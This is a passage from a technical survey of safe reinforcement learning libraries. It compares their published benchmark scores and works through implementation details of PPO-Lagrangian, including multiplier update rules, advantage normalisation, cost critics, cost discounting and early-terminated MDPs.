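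Ji and colleagues did a more informative check of SafePO by running other people's code on the same ten tasks. This included the original code for FOCOPS, a 2020 method that computes an ideal constrained update and then fits the neural network to it. SafePO's version of FOCOPS and the original mostly agree on the velocity tasks. Their returns, as fractions of PPO's, differ by at most 0.08 on five tasks and by 0.21 on Swimmer.

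The original FOCOPS code and SafePO's version do not agree on the navigation tasks. In CarButton1, the original code reaches 53% of PPO's return at six times the cost limit, while SafePO's version reaches 4% at 1.2 times the limit. The FOCOPS paper used velocity tasks, so its settings may suit those tasks and fail elsewhere. The comparison does not separate the effect of the settings from that of the code, but it does show that a reimplementation can match the original on the tasks where the method was developed and still behave very differently on others.

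Ji's group concluded that SafePO did as well as or better than existing implementations. That conclusion depends on their summary score, which divides average return by average cost. With the same return, halving an agent's cost from 20 to 10 doubles its score, although both costs satisfy a limit of 25. For TRPO-Lagrangian, SafePO scores 0.51 and OpenAI's code 0.40. But SafePO's version exceeds the limit on five of the ten tasks and OpenAI's on only three, so a ranking that puts meeting the limit first could favour OpenAI's older code.

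### The same methods in different libraries

SafePO and OmniSafe both publish results for PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each cell in the table gives the return as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's, followed by the cost as a multiple of the limit. OmniSafe publishes raw totals, so its returns are divided by its own PPO returns and its costs by 25 to match SafePO's scale. The last column gives the results Ji's group got by running older code, which was OpenAI's for the Lagrangian methods and the original implementation for FOCOPS.

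| Task | Method | SafePO | OmniSafe | Older code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.51 / 1.03 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.65 / 0.94 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 0.56 / 1.32 | 0.59 / 1.35 | 0.81 / 1.53 |
| CarGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.87 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| CarGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.81 / 1.07 | 0.72 / 1.04 |
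| CarGoal1 | FOCOPS | 0.52 / 0.93 | 0.46 / 1.27 | 0.79 / 2.45 |
| PointButton1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.22 / 1.32 | 0.17 / 0.83 | 0.17 / 0.96 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.27 / 1.29 | 0.26 / 1.25 | 0.21 / 0.92 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 0.25 / 1.53 | 0.22 / 1.53 | 0.70 / 3.74 |
| All | Training steps | 10 million | 10 million | Not stated |
| All | Seeds | "over 3" | 5 | "over 3" |
| All | Cost limit | 25 | 25 | 25 |

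The five seeds come from OmniSafe's published script, which lists only the velocity tasks, so the number for navigation is an assumption.

SafePO and OmniSafe rank the methods identically by return on all three tasks, with TRPO-Lagrangian first, FOCOPS second and PPO-Lagrangian third. When methods must also meet the limit, the two libraries agree only on PointGoal1, where TRPO-Lagrangian is the only feasible method in both. On CarGoal1, the best feasible method is FOCOPS in SafePO and PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe. On PointButton1, no method is feasible in SafePO, but PPO-Lagrangian is feasible in OmniSafe. With the older code, PPO-Lagrangian comes first on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and TRPO-Lagrangian comes first on PointButton1.

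The winner changes easily because many of the costs are close to the limit and vary widely. The cost of OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 is only 0.80 above the limit, with a standard deviation of 34.99, so a few luckier episodes could have brought it within the limit.

SafePO and OmniSafe are also less independent than this kind of test requires. Dividing OmniSafe's PPO costs on the six velocity tasks by 25 gives 38.33, 36.77, 22.00, 38.42, 6.61 and 36.11, the same six numbers that appear in SafePO's table. Separate sets of noisy runs would almost never match to two decimals on every task, so the two tables probably share those runs. The navigation figures differ, so the comparison above uses only navigation tasks.

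### Results that cannot be compared directly

Gronauer's results show how far apart two similar-looking scores can be. In CarReach, as in CarGoal1, a car drives to a series of goals and avoids obstacles. TRPO-Lagrangian earns 82% of the unconstrained return on CarGoal1 in SafePO but only 2% on CarReach, and almost every setting differs:

| | CarGoal1, SafePO | CarReach, RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
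| Simulator | MuJoCo | PyBullet |
| Car | Two independently driven wheels | Four wheels with steering |
| Cost limit | 25 | 10 |
| Longest episode | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Training | 10 million steps | 32 million steps |
| Seeds | "over 3" | 4 |
| Hyperparameters | Library defaults | Search on each task |
| Unconstrained baseline | PPO | TRPO |
| Return / cost | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.02 / 0.78 |

None of Gronauer's four constrained methods earned more than 4% of TRPO's return on CarReach, so the low score probably has more to do with the task and its limit than with the TRPO-Lagrangian code.

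Gronauer's way of choosing settings also affects the scores. For TRPO-Lagrangian, Gronauer tested nine combinations of step size and multiplier learning rate, with four runs for each, and reported the highest return among the combinations that met the limit. The result is probably somewhat optimistic because Gronauer used the same runs to choose the settings and calculate the score. The search was still useful, since no single combination reliably met the limits on every task. Gronauer warns that a comparison based on one configuration can mislead.

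GUARD differs in a more basic way because Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero. The basic multiplier update then becomes

new λ = max(0, λ + ηJ_C)

With a cost limit of zero, λ can rise but never fall, because cost is never negative in these tasks. A Lagrangian agent therefore cannot recover from an overly cautious phase as it can at a limit of 25, where λ can drop. This may help explain why GUARD's Lagrangian methods were the safest of three groups in one comparison but gave up much of their reward with complex robots. A low score in GUARD therefore does not contradict a high one at a limit of 25.

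Comparisons within GUARD are better controlled because every method uses TRPO, the same network size and the same divergence target. The team tuned only the method-specific settings, such as the multiplier's learning rate. The ranking still depended on the robot. On robot arms, Lagrangian methods earned little reward, while methods that correct each unsafe action before the robot takes it did well on both reward and safety. On legged robots, the Lagrangian methods were safer.

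FSRL's README, which has no results table, offers nothing to set beside these scores.

### Shared defaults and shared bugs

The Humanoid velocity task shows most clearly why a common library is useful. In SafePO, CPO and the three methods in the comparison above reach 71% or 72% of PPO's return. In OpenAI's code, CPO and the two Lagrangian methods reach between 5% and 7%. Anyone who added a new method to SafePO and compared it with scores from OpenAI's code could report a tenfold improvement that came entirely from the library. Running every method in one library removes this kind of error.

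A mistake in shared code can affect every method that uses it. OmniSafe's Lagrangian algorithms inherit from a single class for the Lagrange multiplier. SafePO and GUARD keep their algorithms more separate, so a mistake is more likely to stay in one place, but developers may have to correct the same mistake several times.

OmniSafe's changelog records such mistakes. In late February and March 2023, the developers fixed the performance of P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO's objective for exceeding the limit. They also corrected a term in PPO's loss and fixed the performance of the "second order" algorithms, the group that contains TRPO and CPO. In January, they had fixed how the library set seeds. The entries don't give the size of any change in scores. These fixes came early in the library's life, so they may have affected few published papers.

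Later updates also changed OmniSafe's default settings. Another entry, in a copy kept by the software security company Safety, lists new hyperparameters for the first-order algorithms, which include PPO and FOCOPS. It also lists a performance fix and new settings for Simmer, a relative of Sauté RL. According to Ecosyste.ms, the developers later moved CRPO, a method that switches between raising reward and lowering cost, from PPO to TRPO. Two papers that report results for "CRPO in OmniSafe" could therefore have used different base learners. Other updates changed both an algorithm's settings and its published benchmark results, so the reference scores also depend on when someone reads them.

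Shared code also lets fixes spread faster. One user found that OmniSafe did not automatically restart finished episodes in MuJoCo tasks and submitted a fix. If each research group had kept its own copy of the code, each would have had to find the problem itself.

According to its documentation, SafePO updates the Lagrange multiplier with Adam to make it change more smoothly. But Gronauer found that in TRPO-Lagrangian, Adam made the cost oscillate more than plain gradient steps did. Both observations may be correct, because the two optimisers turn the same learning rate into very different step sizes. A researcher who installs SafePO gets Adam by default, however, and may attribute any oscillation it causes to Lagrangian methods in general.

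Safe reinforcement learning libraries also influence research on industrial problems. Ramanujam and colleagues used OmniSafe to test eight safe reinforcement learning methods on problems such as scheduling power plants, managing inventory and blending fuels. They judged feasibility against a cost limit of 25, a number familiar from Safety Gym. In Safety Gym, cost is the number of unsafe steps, but in their tasks it is a sum of penalties for things like overfull storage or missed demand, so the two limits aren't comparable.

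In four of their environments, P3O's cost differed greatly between training and evaluation. P3O also does badly in OmniSafe's own benchmark, with a return of 1.6 on PointGoal1 against 12.96 for PPO-Lagrangian. The method may be weak, the settings may be poor, or OmniSafe's version may still contain an error. More experiments in OmniSafe could rule out poor settings but could not distinguish a weak method from a faulty implementation. Running P3O's original code on PointGoal1 would be a better test, as it was for FOCOPS.

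## Source code compared: what runs under the name PPO-Lagrangian

Reading the source code of two programs can show whether they perform the same calculation, but not how much a difference between them affects the results. Changing one line may halve the return on one task and have no effect on another, so measuring its effect requires an experiment that changes only that line. *CRAX* reports results for its own PPO-Lagrangian and OmniSafe's on a task that trains a simulated ant to run under a speed limit. The two programs differ in network size, optimiser settings and how they handle actions, and they ran on different versions of the physics simulator. Despite these differences, both reached a return of about 3,000, with a cost that oscillated around the limit of 25.

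The differences begin with PPO itself. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists coding choices that descriptions of the algorithm usually leave out, and traces them through the history of baselines, OpenAI's official repository for PPO. OpenAI reorganised that code several times, so "the official PPO" is ambiguous without a date. CleanRL, a library that keeps each algorithm in a single file, lists 13 core details and links them to lines in OpenAI's code. PPO-Lagrangian inherits all of these choices and adds several more for the Lagrange multiplier.

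### Five programs side by side

The table covers seven details of the base learner and seven of the multiplier. The safety-starter-agents column is based on the paper by Ray and colleagues and SourcePulse's summary of the repository. The OmniSafe and FSRL columns are based on source code and official documentation, the SafePO column is based on its documentation, and the CRAX column is based on its paper. "Optional" means the user controls the detail through a setting, and a dash means these sources don't specify it.

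| Detail | safety-starter-agents | OmniSafe | SafePO | FSRL | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation normalisation | No | Optional | Yes | — | Yes |
| Reward normalisation | No | Optional | Optional | Off by default | Fixed factor of 0.1 |
| Value-loss clipping | No | — | — | Off by default | — |
| Early stopping on policy change | Yes | Optional | Has a divergence target | Target of 0.02 | — |
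| Advantage normalisation | — | Optional, separate for reward and cost | — | On by default | Yes |
| Policy network (hidden layers) | 2 × 256 | 2 × 64 | 2 × 64, with 256 for Doggo and Ant | — | 4 × 32 |
| Actions | — | Clipped by the simulator | Rescaled to the range −1 to 1 | Clipped, then rescaled | Squashed with tanh |
| Starting λ | — | User setting | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning rate of λ | — | User setting | 0.035 | Three PID gains: 0.05, 0.0005, 0.1 | 3, on cost per step |
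| Optimiser of λ | — | Any PyTorch optimiser, chosen by name | Adam | PID rule | — |
| How λ stays non-negative | — | Negative values become 0 | — | Negative values become 0 | — |
| Cap on λ | — | Optional, none by default | — | None | None listed |
| λ update relative to policy update | — | Before | Before | Before | — |
| Division by 1 + λ | — | Yes | Yes | Yes, by default | — |

Ray and colleagues' paper gives none of the seven multiplier settings, although PPO-Lagrangian is one of its main baselines. Anyone rebuilding that baseline has to get them from the repository.

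### Details of the base learner

Observation normalisation puts all sensor readings on a similar scale by subtracting each reading's running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. If speeds so far have averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a speed of 3 becomes 2. These statistics shift as the robot learns to move differently, so the same situation can produce different network inputs early and late in training. Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym's readings to stay small, but later found that some still became large and suggested that rescaling them might help. Their own PPO did not rescale the readings, but SafePO does, and its documentation reports that doing so consistently improved results.

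Reward normalisation rescales the reward in a similar way. CRAX simply multiplies every reward by 0.1. A constant factor doesn't change which policy is best in ordinary PPO, but in PPO-Lagrangian it shifts the balance between reward and cost, just as a new task version with smaller rewards does. CRAX's agent maximises 0.1 J_R − λJ_C, so λ = 0.1 has the same effect as λ = 1 with unscaled rewards.

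OmniSafe and SafePO can also normalise costs. A program that does this has to keep the raw costs to compare with the limit, because a limit of 25 is measured in steps in a hazard, not in normalised units.

Value-loss clipping restricts how far the critic's prediction can usefully move on one batch, much as PPO's main clip does for the policy. An older version of Tianshou, on which FSRL builds, calculates the critic's loss as

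loss = ½ max[(R − V)², (R − V_clip)²],  V_clip = V_old + clip(V − V_old, −ε, ε)

where R is the return that the critic should predict, V_old its prediction before the update and V its prediction now. Suppose V_old is 10, R is 12 and ε is 0.2. At V = 11 the plain squared error is 1, but the clipped version still uses 10.2 and gives 3.24. The loss takes the larger number, so it stops falling once the prediction passes 10.2. A step of 0.2 is tiny if returns run into the thousands and large if the program has normalised them to around 1, so the effect of this detail depends on the reward scale. The steps for updating a critic in OmniSafe's *Base On-policy Algorithms* include an optional limit on the gradient but no value-loss clipping.

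Early stopping limits how many times the learner reuses a batch by checking the KL divergence against a target after each pass over the data. Ray and colleagues based their PPO on Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library. Spinning Up's page on the algorithm, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, lists a default target of 0.01. FSRL's default is 0.02. CRAX's settings have no target and fix the number of passes at six per batch.

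The position of the early-stopping check can also matter. In OmniSafe's FOCOPS code, one loop trains the policy and both critics, so an early stop also ends the critics' training on that batch. A program that trains its critics in a separate loop would keep training them, so two programs with the same divergence target could have critics of different quality.

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides them by their standard deviation. Plain PPO has only one set of advantages. PPO-Lagrangian has two, and a program can normalise them separately or normalise only the combination. Suppose the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cost advantages one of 0.1. If the program first divides each set by its own standard deviation, the combination is

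A_r / 0.5 − λA_c / 0.1 = 2(A_r − 5λA_c)

so λ = 1 now weights cost as heavily as λ = 5 would without normalisation. The multiplier's printed value is therefore hard to interpret without this detail. It also changes during training, because the two standard deviations do.

Network size is easier to compare. For a robot with 60 sensor readings and two controls, a policy with two layers of 64 units has about 8,000 parameters, and one with two layers of 256 has about 82,000. CRAX combines a small policy of four 32-unit layers with much larger critics of five 256-unit layers. FSRL multiplies the weights of the policy's last layer by 0.01 before training, which keeps the average action close to zero at first.

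The last base-learner detail is how the code handles actions outside the permitted range. A policy of this kind usually draws each action from an unbounded normal distribution, but the robot accepts only values within a fixed range such as −1 to 1. The code can clip the draw, which turns 1.7 into 1, or squash it with the tanh function, which turns 1.7 into about 0.94 and never quite reaches 1. With clipping, draws of 1.7 and 3 move the robot identically, although the learner assigns them different probabilities.

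*CRAX* reports that on the ant task, OmniSafe's untrained agent started with a return near −175 and CRAX's near −10. The task subtracts a penalty for large actions, and OmniSafe's penalty was calculated from the raw sampled actions, before the simulator clipped them. CRAX squashes its actions, which kept the penalty small from the first step. The gap closed during training, but such a penalty could still slow one program's early learning more than the other's.

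### Details of the multiplier

The multiplier λ must not become negative, because a negative value would reward the agent for causing cost. OmniSafe and FSRL both replace any negative result with zero. A program can instead learn an unrestricted number x and use the softplus function, λ = log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. The learning rate then applies to x rather than λ. When λ is near 0.001, it changes only about a thousandth as fast as x, so the same nominal rate produces much smaller steps in λ.

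Starting values sometimes change between versions of the same library. One version of OmniSafe raises any starting value below 0.00001 to that number, while another accepts zero. This difference is unlikely to affect a score, but a user who knows only the library's name would miss it.

A cap on the multiplier λ matters most when the agent cannot yet meet the limit. Suppose the cost stays at 50 for 100 updates, with a limit of 25 and the basic rule at a rate of 0.035. Each update raises λ by 0.875, so it reaches about 87.5. If the cost then settles at 20, λ falls by only 0.175 per update and takes 500 updates to return to zero. With a cap of 10, it would take 57. An entire training run in an example from OmniSafe's documentation lasts 500 updates (10 million steps at 20,000 per update).

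OmniSafe updates the multiplier λ before the policy, so λ already reflects the batch that trains the policy. FSRL and the example code in SafePO's documentation use the same order. In the opposite order, the policy trains with a λ from before that batch and responds to a violation one update late. One update is a small part of a 500-update run, but a delay can make a feedback loop oscillate more.

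The division by 1 + λ turns the combined advantage into a weighted difference:

(A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ) = [1 / (1 + λ)] A_r − [λ / (1 + λ)] A_c

The weights on reward and cost always add up to 1. At λ = 9, they are 0.1 and 0.9. Without the division by 1 + λ, they would be 1 and 9, and the policy's gradient would grow with λ. FSRL applies the same factor to the loss instead of the advantage, and a comment in its code cites a 2020 paper on PID multipliers as the source of the idea.

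The effect of dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ depends on the rest of the program. If the program normalises the advantage afterwards, the factor cancels exactly. If Adam trains the policy, a constant factor mostly cancels, because Adam rescales each step. The division has a clearer effect when the loss also contains an undivided term, such as the entropy bonus that many PPO programs add to keep actions random. At λ = 9, the division cuts the reward signal to a tenth, so the entropy bonus becomes ten times as important relative to reward. A cautious agent might therefore behave more randomly.

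### Where documentation and code disagree

OmniSafe's code updates the Lagrange multiplier before the policy updates for a batch, but the tutorial text describes updating it after all of them. A list of functions further down the same tutorial matches the code's order.

The tutorial's formula for the policy objective also omits the division by 1 + λ. For the multiplier, the tutorial and OmniSafe's reference page both give the basic update rule, but the code passes the gradient to whichever PyTorch optimiser the user chooses. The formula is therefore exact for plain gradient descent but wrong for Adam. A reader who followed the tutorial correctly could end up with a different order, step size and policy gradient scale from those in the code.

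OmniSafe's code takes the average episode cost for the multiplier from the logger, the component that records training statistics. A setting controls the length of the window over which the logger averages rewards. If the same window applies to cost, lengthening it to smooth the plots would also make the multiplier respond more slowly.

The "PPO-Lagrangian agent" in FSRL's *Get Started* uses the PID multiplier by default, and follows the basic rule only if the user sets two of the three gains to zero. OmniSafe keeps its PID multiplier in a separate class, and CRAX lists PPO with a PID multiplier as a separate method, PPOPID. A paper that compares "PPO-Lagrangian" from FSRL with "PPO-Lagrangian" from OmniSafe may therefore be comparing two algorithms that CRAX lists separately.

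FSRL's example scripts can safeguard against undocumented changes by comparing a user's settings with the defaults and naming the experiment after the differences. This helps only if readers know which version's defaults applied.

### One multiplier update, worked through

SafePO's default values give a convenient example. Let λ be 0.001, the learning rate 0.035, the average episode cost 50 and the limit 25. A plain gradient step gives

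λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876

SafePO uses Adam, which divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step that estimate is the size of the gradient itself, so the result is 1 whatever the violation:

λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × 1 = 0.036

CRAX compares the cost per step with the limit per step. For an episode of 1,000 steps these are 0.05 and 0.025. With λ starting at 0 and a rate of 3, the new value is

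λ = 0 + 3 × (0.05 − 0.025) = 0.075

This assumes a plain gradient step, since CRAX's paper doesn't name an optimiser for the multiplier.

FSRL's default rule adds three terms, one for the current excess, one for the accumulated excess and one for its increase since the last update. On the first update all three quantities are 25:

λ = 0.05 × 25 + 0.0005 × 25 + 0.1 × 25 ≈ 3.76

If the cost is still 50 at the next update, the third term becomes zero and λ drops to about 1.28, even though the agent is no safer. FSRL's version of the basic rule uses only the accumulated term, so the first update would set λ to 0.0125.

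The effect of these values on learning can be seen in an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1, meaning that it is better than expected for reward and worse than expected for cost by the same amount. The last column divides by 1 + λ in every row, although CRAX's paper does not mention this.

| Rule | Starting λ | Nominal rate | New λ | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
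| Plain gradient | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.876 | 0.07 |
| Adam (SafePO) | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Cost per step (CRAX) | 0 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.86 |
| PID (FSRL) | 0 | 0.05, 0.0005, 0.1 | 3.76 | −0.58 |

With the plain gradient step, the policy update barely raises the action's probability. With Adam, the update raises it nearly as much as unconstrained PPO would. FSRL's default lowers it. All four programs use the same episodes, and any of them could appear in a paper as PPO-Lagrangian.

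At a steady cost of 50, Adam needs 25 updates to raise λ to the value that the plain rule reaches in one. Adam also reacts late when the cost falls, because it averages recent gradients. With its usual averaging factor of 0.9, if the cost has been 50 for a long time and then drops to 20, λ keeps rising for another 17 updates, while the plain rule would lower it at once. This delay is one possible reason for the larger cost oscillations that Gronauer saw with Adam. Experiments that vary only the multiplier's update rule can test this explanation.

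No fixed factor converts a learning rate for the plain rule into one for Adam. At the same learning rate, the plain rule's first step is 25 times as large as Adam's when the cost exceeds the limit by 25, the same size when the excess is 1, and one fifth as large when the excess is 0.2.

CRAX's rate can be converted to a rate on cost per episode, but the factor depends on how long the task's episodes last. With 1,000-step episodes, a rate of 3 on cost per step equals 0.003 on cost per episode. As a plain step, that is about a twelfth of SafePO's 0.035, although the unconverted 3 is about 86 times as large. The same setting equals 0.015 in CRAX's reaching task, where episodes last 200 steps, and 0.0015 in its pushing task, where they last 2,000. CRAX also multiplies rewards by 0.1. Unless the program normalises the reward and cost advantages separately, λ = 0.075 in CRAX therefore balances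 reward and cost as 0.75 would with unscaled rewards, which is close to the plain rule's 0.876.

Even within CRAX, the rate is expressed differently for two methods. PPO-Lagrangian has a rate of 3. A Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience, has a rate of 0.01 per episode, which the program divides by the episode length.

Multiplier learning rates from different papers therefore can't be compared directly. A comparison also requires the optimiser, the unit of cost, the number of updates in a run, any scaling of rewards or advantages and any transformation of λ. For example, Ji's and Spoor's groups share a nominal rate of 0.035, but if Spoor's group used plain gradient steps instead of Adam, an episode cost of 50 would have moved its multiplier 25 times as far on the first update as Adam would have.

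## Derivation and testing: cost critics, cost discounting and early termination

A Lagrangian program uses every recorded cost twice. It adds up the costs in each episode and uses the average total to adjust the multiplier λ. It also trains a cost critic on the recorded costs, and the critic's predictions determine which actions λ discourages. These two uses treat time differently, and some of the consequences can be derived from the formulas alone. A derivation can prove how much two quantities differ, but not how much that difference changes a trained agent's score, because learning may correct the error or make it worse.

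### From a recorded cost to a policy update

When collecting experience, OmniSafe (2023) adds each step's original cost to a running total for the episode and stores a separate copy for the learner. Cost normalisation changes only the learner's copy.

The cost critic predicts V_C(s), the discounted cost still to come from state s. The program compares its predictions before and after each action:

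δ_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t)

Suppose the robot turns towards a hazard and the prediction rises from 2 to 2.6. With γ = 0.99 and no cost yet, δ is 0 + 0.99 × 2.6 − 2 ≈ 0.57. The positive value marks the turn as worse than expected for safety, although the robot hasn't entered the hazard. Generalised advantage estimation then adds the comparisons from later steps:

A_C,t = δ_t + γκδ_{t+1} + (γκ)²δ_{t+2} + …

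where κ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the later terms fade. The critic's new training target is this advantage plus its old prediction.

The buffer code in OmniSafe (2022) has separate κ settings for reward and cost but a single γ for both. Its option to standardise reward advantages subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, while the matching option for cost only subtracts the mean. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, 0.5 for reward and 0.1 for cost, the combined advantage becomes 2A_r − λA_c. Setting λ = 1 therefore weights cost like an unscaled λ of 0.5, instead of the 5 that would result if both advantages were divided by their standard deviations.

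OmniSafe updates the multiplier λ from the average total cost of finished episodes, not from the critic's estimates. An episode cut short by the end of a batch still trains the critic but doesn't count towards that average, so a small batch may leave few episodes to average. OmniSafe's recipe for runs of 1 million steps uses 2,048 steps per batch, enough for two full episodes of 1,000 steps with 48 steps left over. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the average of two has a standard error of about 21, nearly as large as the cost limit of 25.

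### Separate and shared critics

Ray and colleagues used separate networks for the policy and the value functions. OmniSafe has one critic for reward and another for cost, and FSRL has one for reward plus one for each constraint.

A program could instead pass the observations through shared layers that end in two outputs, V_R and V_C. This saves computation, and both predictions can use features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. But the shared layers then have to minimise a combined loss:

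loss = (R − V_R)² + w(C − V_C)²

R and C are the training targets for reward and cost. If typical errors are 5 for reward and 0.5 for cost, the squared errors are 25 and 0.25. With a cost weight of w = 1, about 99% of the loss comes from reward, so the shared layers learn mainly to predict reward. Setting w = 100 would balance the two, but the right value changes as the agent becomes safer and its costs shrink. Separate critics avoid this conflict.

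That argument is a derivation, and the closest experiment covered here tests a different kind of sharing. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the agent used a small recurrent network to summarise recent steps. It learned better when the policy and the reward critic each had their own summary network than when they shared one. The agent had no cost critic, so the result supports separate cost critics only by analogy.

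### When costs are rare

A cost critic learns little from data that contain few costs. Sun's group tested Point-Gather, the apples-and-bombs task from the CPO paper, with a cost limit of 0.1, which allows an average of one bomb every ten episodes. Their PPO-Lagrangian baseline used batches of 1,000 steps for tasks with episodes of at most 32 steps. If every episode lasted 32 steps, an agent at the limit would hit about three bombs per batch.

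With so few examples, a critic may predict nearly the same small number everywhere. The comparison δ is then close to zero until a cost occurs and close to 1 when it does, so the critic doesn't predict the cost in advance. Only κ then assigns part of the cost to earlier actions. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, an action ten steps before the collision is assigned about 54% of the cost, and one 50 steps before is assigned about 5%. With κ = 0.5, the value Achiam and colleagues chose for CPO's more complex robots, an action ten steps before is assigned less than a thousandth. A low κ therefore relies heavily on an accurate critic.

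The multiplier still responds to the true total cost. If that cost stays above the limit, λ keeps rising and amplifies a cost advantage that is mostly noise, so the agent can lose reward without becoming safer. Low return with excess cost is common in OmniSafe's results. On CarButton1, for example, PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 0.33 and a cost of 55.5. However, costs are frequent in that task, so rare costs cannot explain the result, and a hard task or poor settings could produce the same pattern.

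The cost critic can also become weaker as the agent becomes safer, because it is trained on fewer examples of danger. Methods such as PPO discard each batch after use, and Ray and colleagues note that an agent without a store of old experience has to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. A weaker critic could contribute to the oscillation of cost around the limit, although the multiplier's delay also produces oscillation. An experiment could separate the two causes by training the cost critic on extra examples from older batches while leaving the multiplier rule unchanged.

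### A discounted limit and a plain total

Suppose an agent incurs an average cost of 0.025 at every step of a 1,000-step episode. The plain total is 1,000 × 0.025 = 25. The discounted total with γ = 0.99 is

0.025 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹⁹) = 0.025 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.5

The discounted total is a tenth of the plain one. A limit of 25 on the discounted total would allow an average cost of 0.25 per step, or about 250 unsafe steps per episode. The gap depends strongly on γ:

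| Discount γ | Discounted total at 0.025 per step | Unsafe steps under a discounted limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 0.995 | 5.0 | 126 |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 40 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

*CRAX* defines the constraint with discounted costs but estimates them with undiscounted episode costs, using a limit of 25. Its formula also requires the limit to hold from every starting state, whereas its experiments average over 128 episodes. It says the papers behind Safety-Gymnasium, SafeOR-Gym and Safe-Control-Gym also use the discounted form. Ji and colleagues, who built Safety-Gymnasium, likewise compare undiscounted episode costs with a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by defining and measuring cost as an undiscounted sum.

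If a program enforced the discounted definition literally, the cost limit would have no effect on many benchmark tasks. OmniSafe's unconstrained PPO has an undiscounted cost of 55.72 on PointGoal1. If that cost is spread evenly over the episode, the discounted cost is about 5.6, far below the limit of 25, so an agent could ignore safety and still satisfy the constraint. By the same calculation, the limit would bind on only two of OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks, CarButton1 and CarButton2.

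The programs control the undiscounted total cost, so published agents don't behave this way. OmniSafe's multiplier uses the undiscounted sum of original costs, while its cost critic and cost advantages use γ. FSRL's documentation gives one discount, 0.99 by default, for both reward and cost, and its code compares the cost recorded during training with the limit. The paper by Ray and colleagues implies that the multiplier uses the undiscounted total, since the constraint does. It doesn't give the cost critic's discount, so the paper alone doesn't show whether the 2019 program had the same mismatch in its gradient.

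The multiplier λ can compensate for a constant factor. If every cost advantage is ten times too small, λ can grow until the plain cost reaches 25. But discounting still changes which actions the agent avoids. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 immediately and causes a cost of 2 after 200 steps. With λ = 1, its undiscounted value is 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent should avoid it. Discounting shrinks the cost to 2 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27, which raises the value to +0.73. Discouraging the action would then require a λ of at least 3.7, which would make the agent too cautious about immediate costs.

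Dividing the limit by ten doesn't fully reconcile the two definitions either, because costs may be spread unevenly over an episode. An agent that spends its first 25 steps in a hazard and then drives safely has a plain cost of 25 and a discounted cost of about 22. An agent that drives safely for 500 steps, then stays in a hazard for the other 500, has a plain cost of 500 but a discounted cost of only 0.65. PPO in OmniSafe is unlikely to exploit this directly. Its buffer gives every step equal weight in the policy update, so late actions matter as much as early ones, and each advantage discounts costs from its own step onwards. The remaining problem is mostly short-sightedness, since a cost 100 steps ahead has about 37% of its full weight.

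CPO has no slowly adapting multiplier to compensate for the tenfold difference between undiscounted and discounted costs. It compares the current excess over the cost limit with the predicted effect of a policy change. If the undiscounted cost is 50 and the limit is 25, the excess is 25 undiscounted but only about 2.5 discounted. A program that combined the undiscounted excess with a discounted prediction would try to make a correction roughly ten times larger than necessary, and would often take recovery steps that ignore reward. The size of this error in a real library depends on whether its code converts the units.

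The mismatch also affects how researchers read training logs. OmniSafe logs the cost critic's predictions alongside the episode cost. If an agent is at the limit of 25 and its costs are evenly spread, the critic should predict about 2.5. Someone who compared that prediction with the limit would wrongly conclude that the agent was far below it.

These calculations don't measure the effect of cost discounting on benchmark scores. Changing γ in OmniSafe or FSRL wouldn't isolate that effect, because both libraries apply the same γ to reward, and PPO is sensitive to its reward discount. An experiment could isolate it by adding a separate discount for cost, trying 0.99 and 0.999, and leaving everything else unchanged.

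### Ending the episode at a violation

Sun and colleagues propose removing the multiplier. Their early terminated MDP keeps a running total b of the costs in an episode. While b is within the limit, the agent earns its normal reward. Once b exceeds the limit, the episode ends and the agent receives a final reward r_e, usually negative. This makes the problem unconstrained, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can tackle it.

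They prove that the new problem has the same best policy as the original if r_e is low enough. Episodes never end early under a policy that respects the limit, so it earns the same return in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit gets only the reward earned before termination, plus r_e. If the best safe policy earns 15 and an unsafe one can earn 25 before termination, the safe policy is better for any r_e below −10.

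The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where every run of a fixed policy from the same start has the same cost. PointGoal1 has random layouts, so early termination would cut off some episodes even when the policy meets the cost limit on average. The method therefore solves a stricter problem there, as Sauté RL does.

A second result concerns speed. In a deterministic problem with a finite number of states, where the agent can never leave the forbidden states once it enters them, ending the episode spares it from exploring them. Sun and colleagues compare worst-case regret, the total reward an algorithm loses relative to the best policy while it learns. Without early termination, this is larger by at least the factor

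|S| / (|S| − |S_C| + 1)

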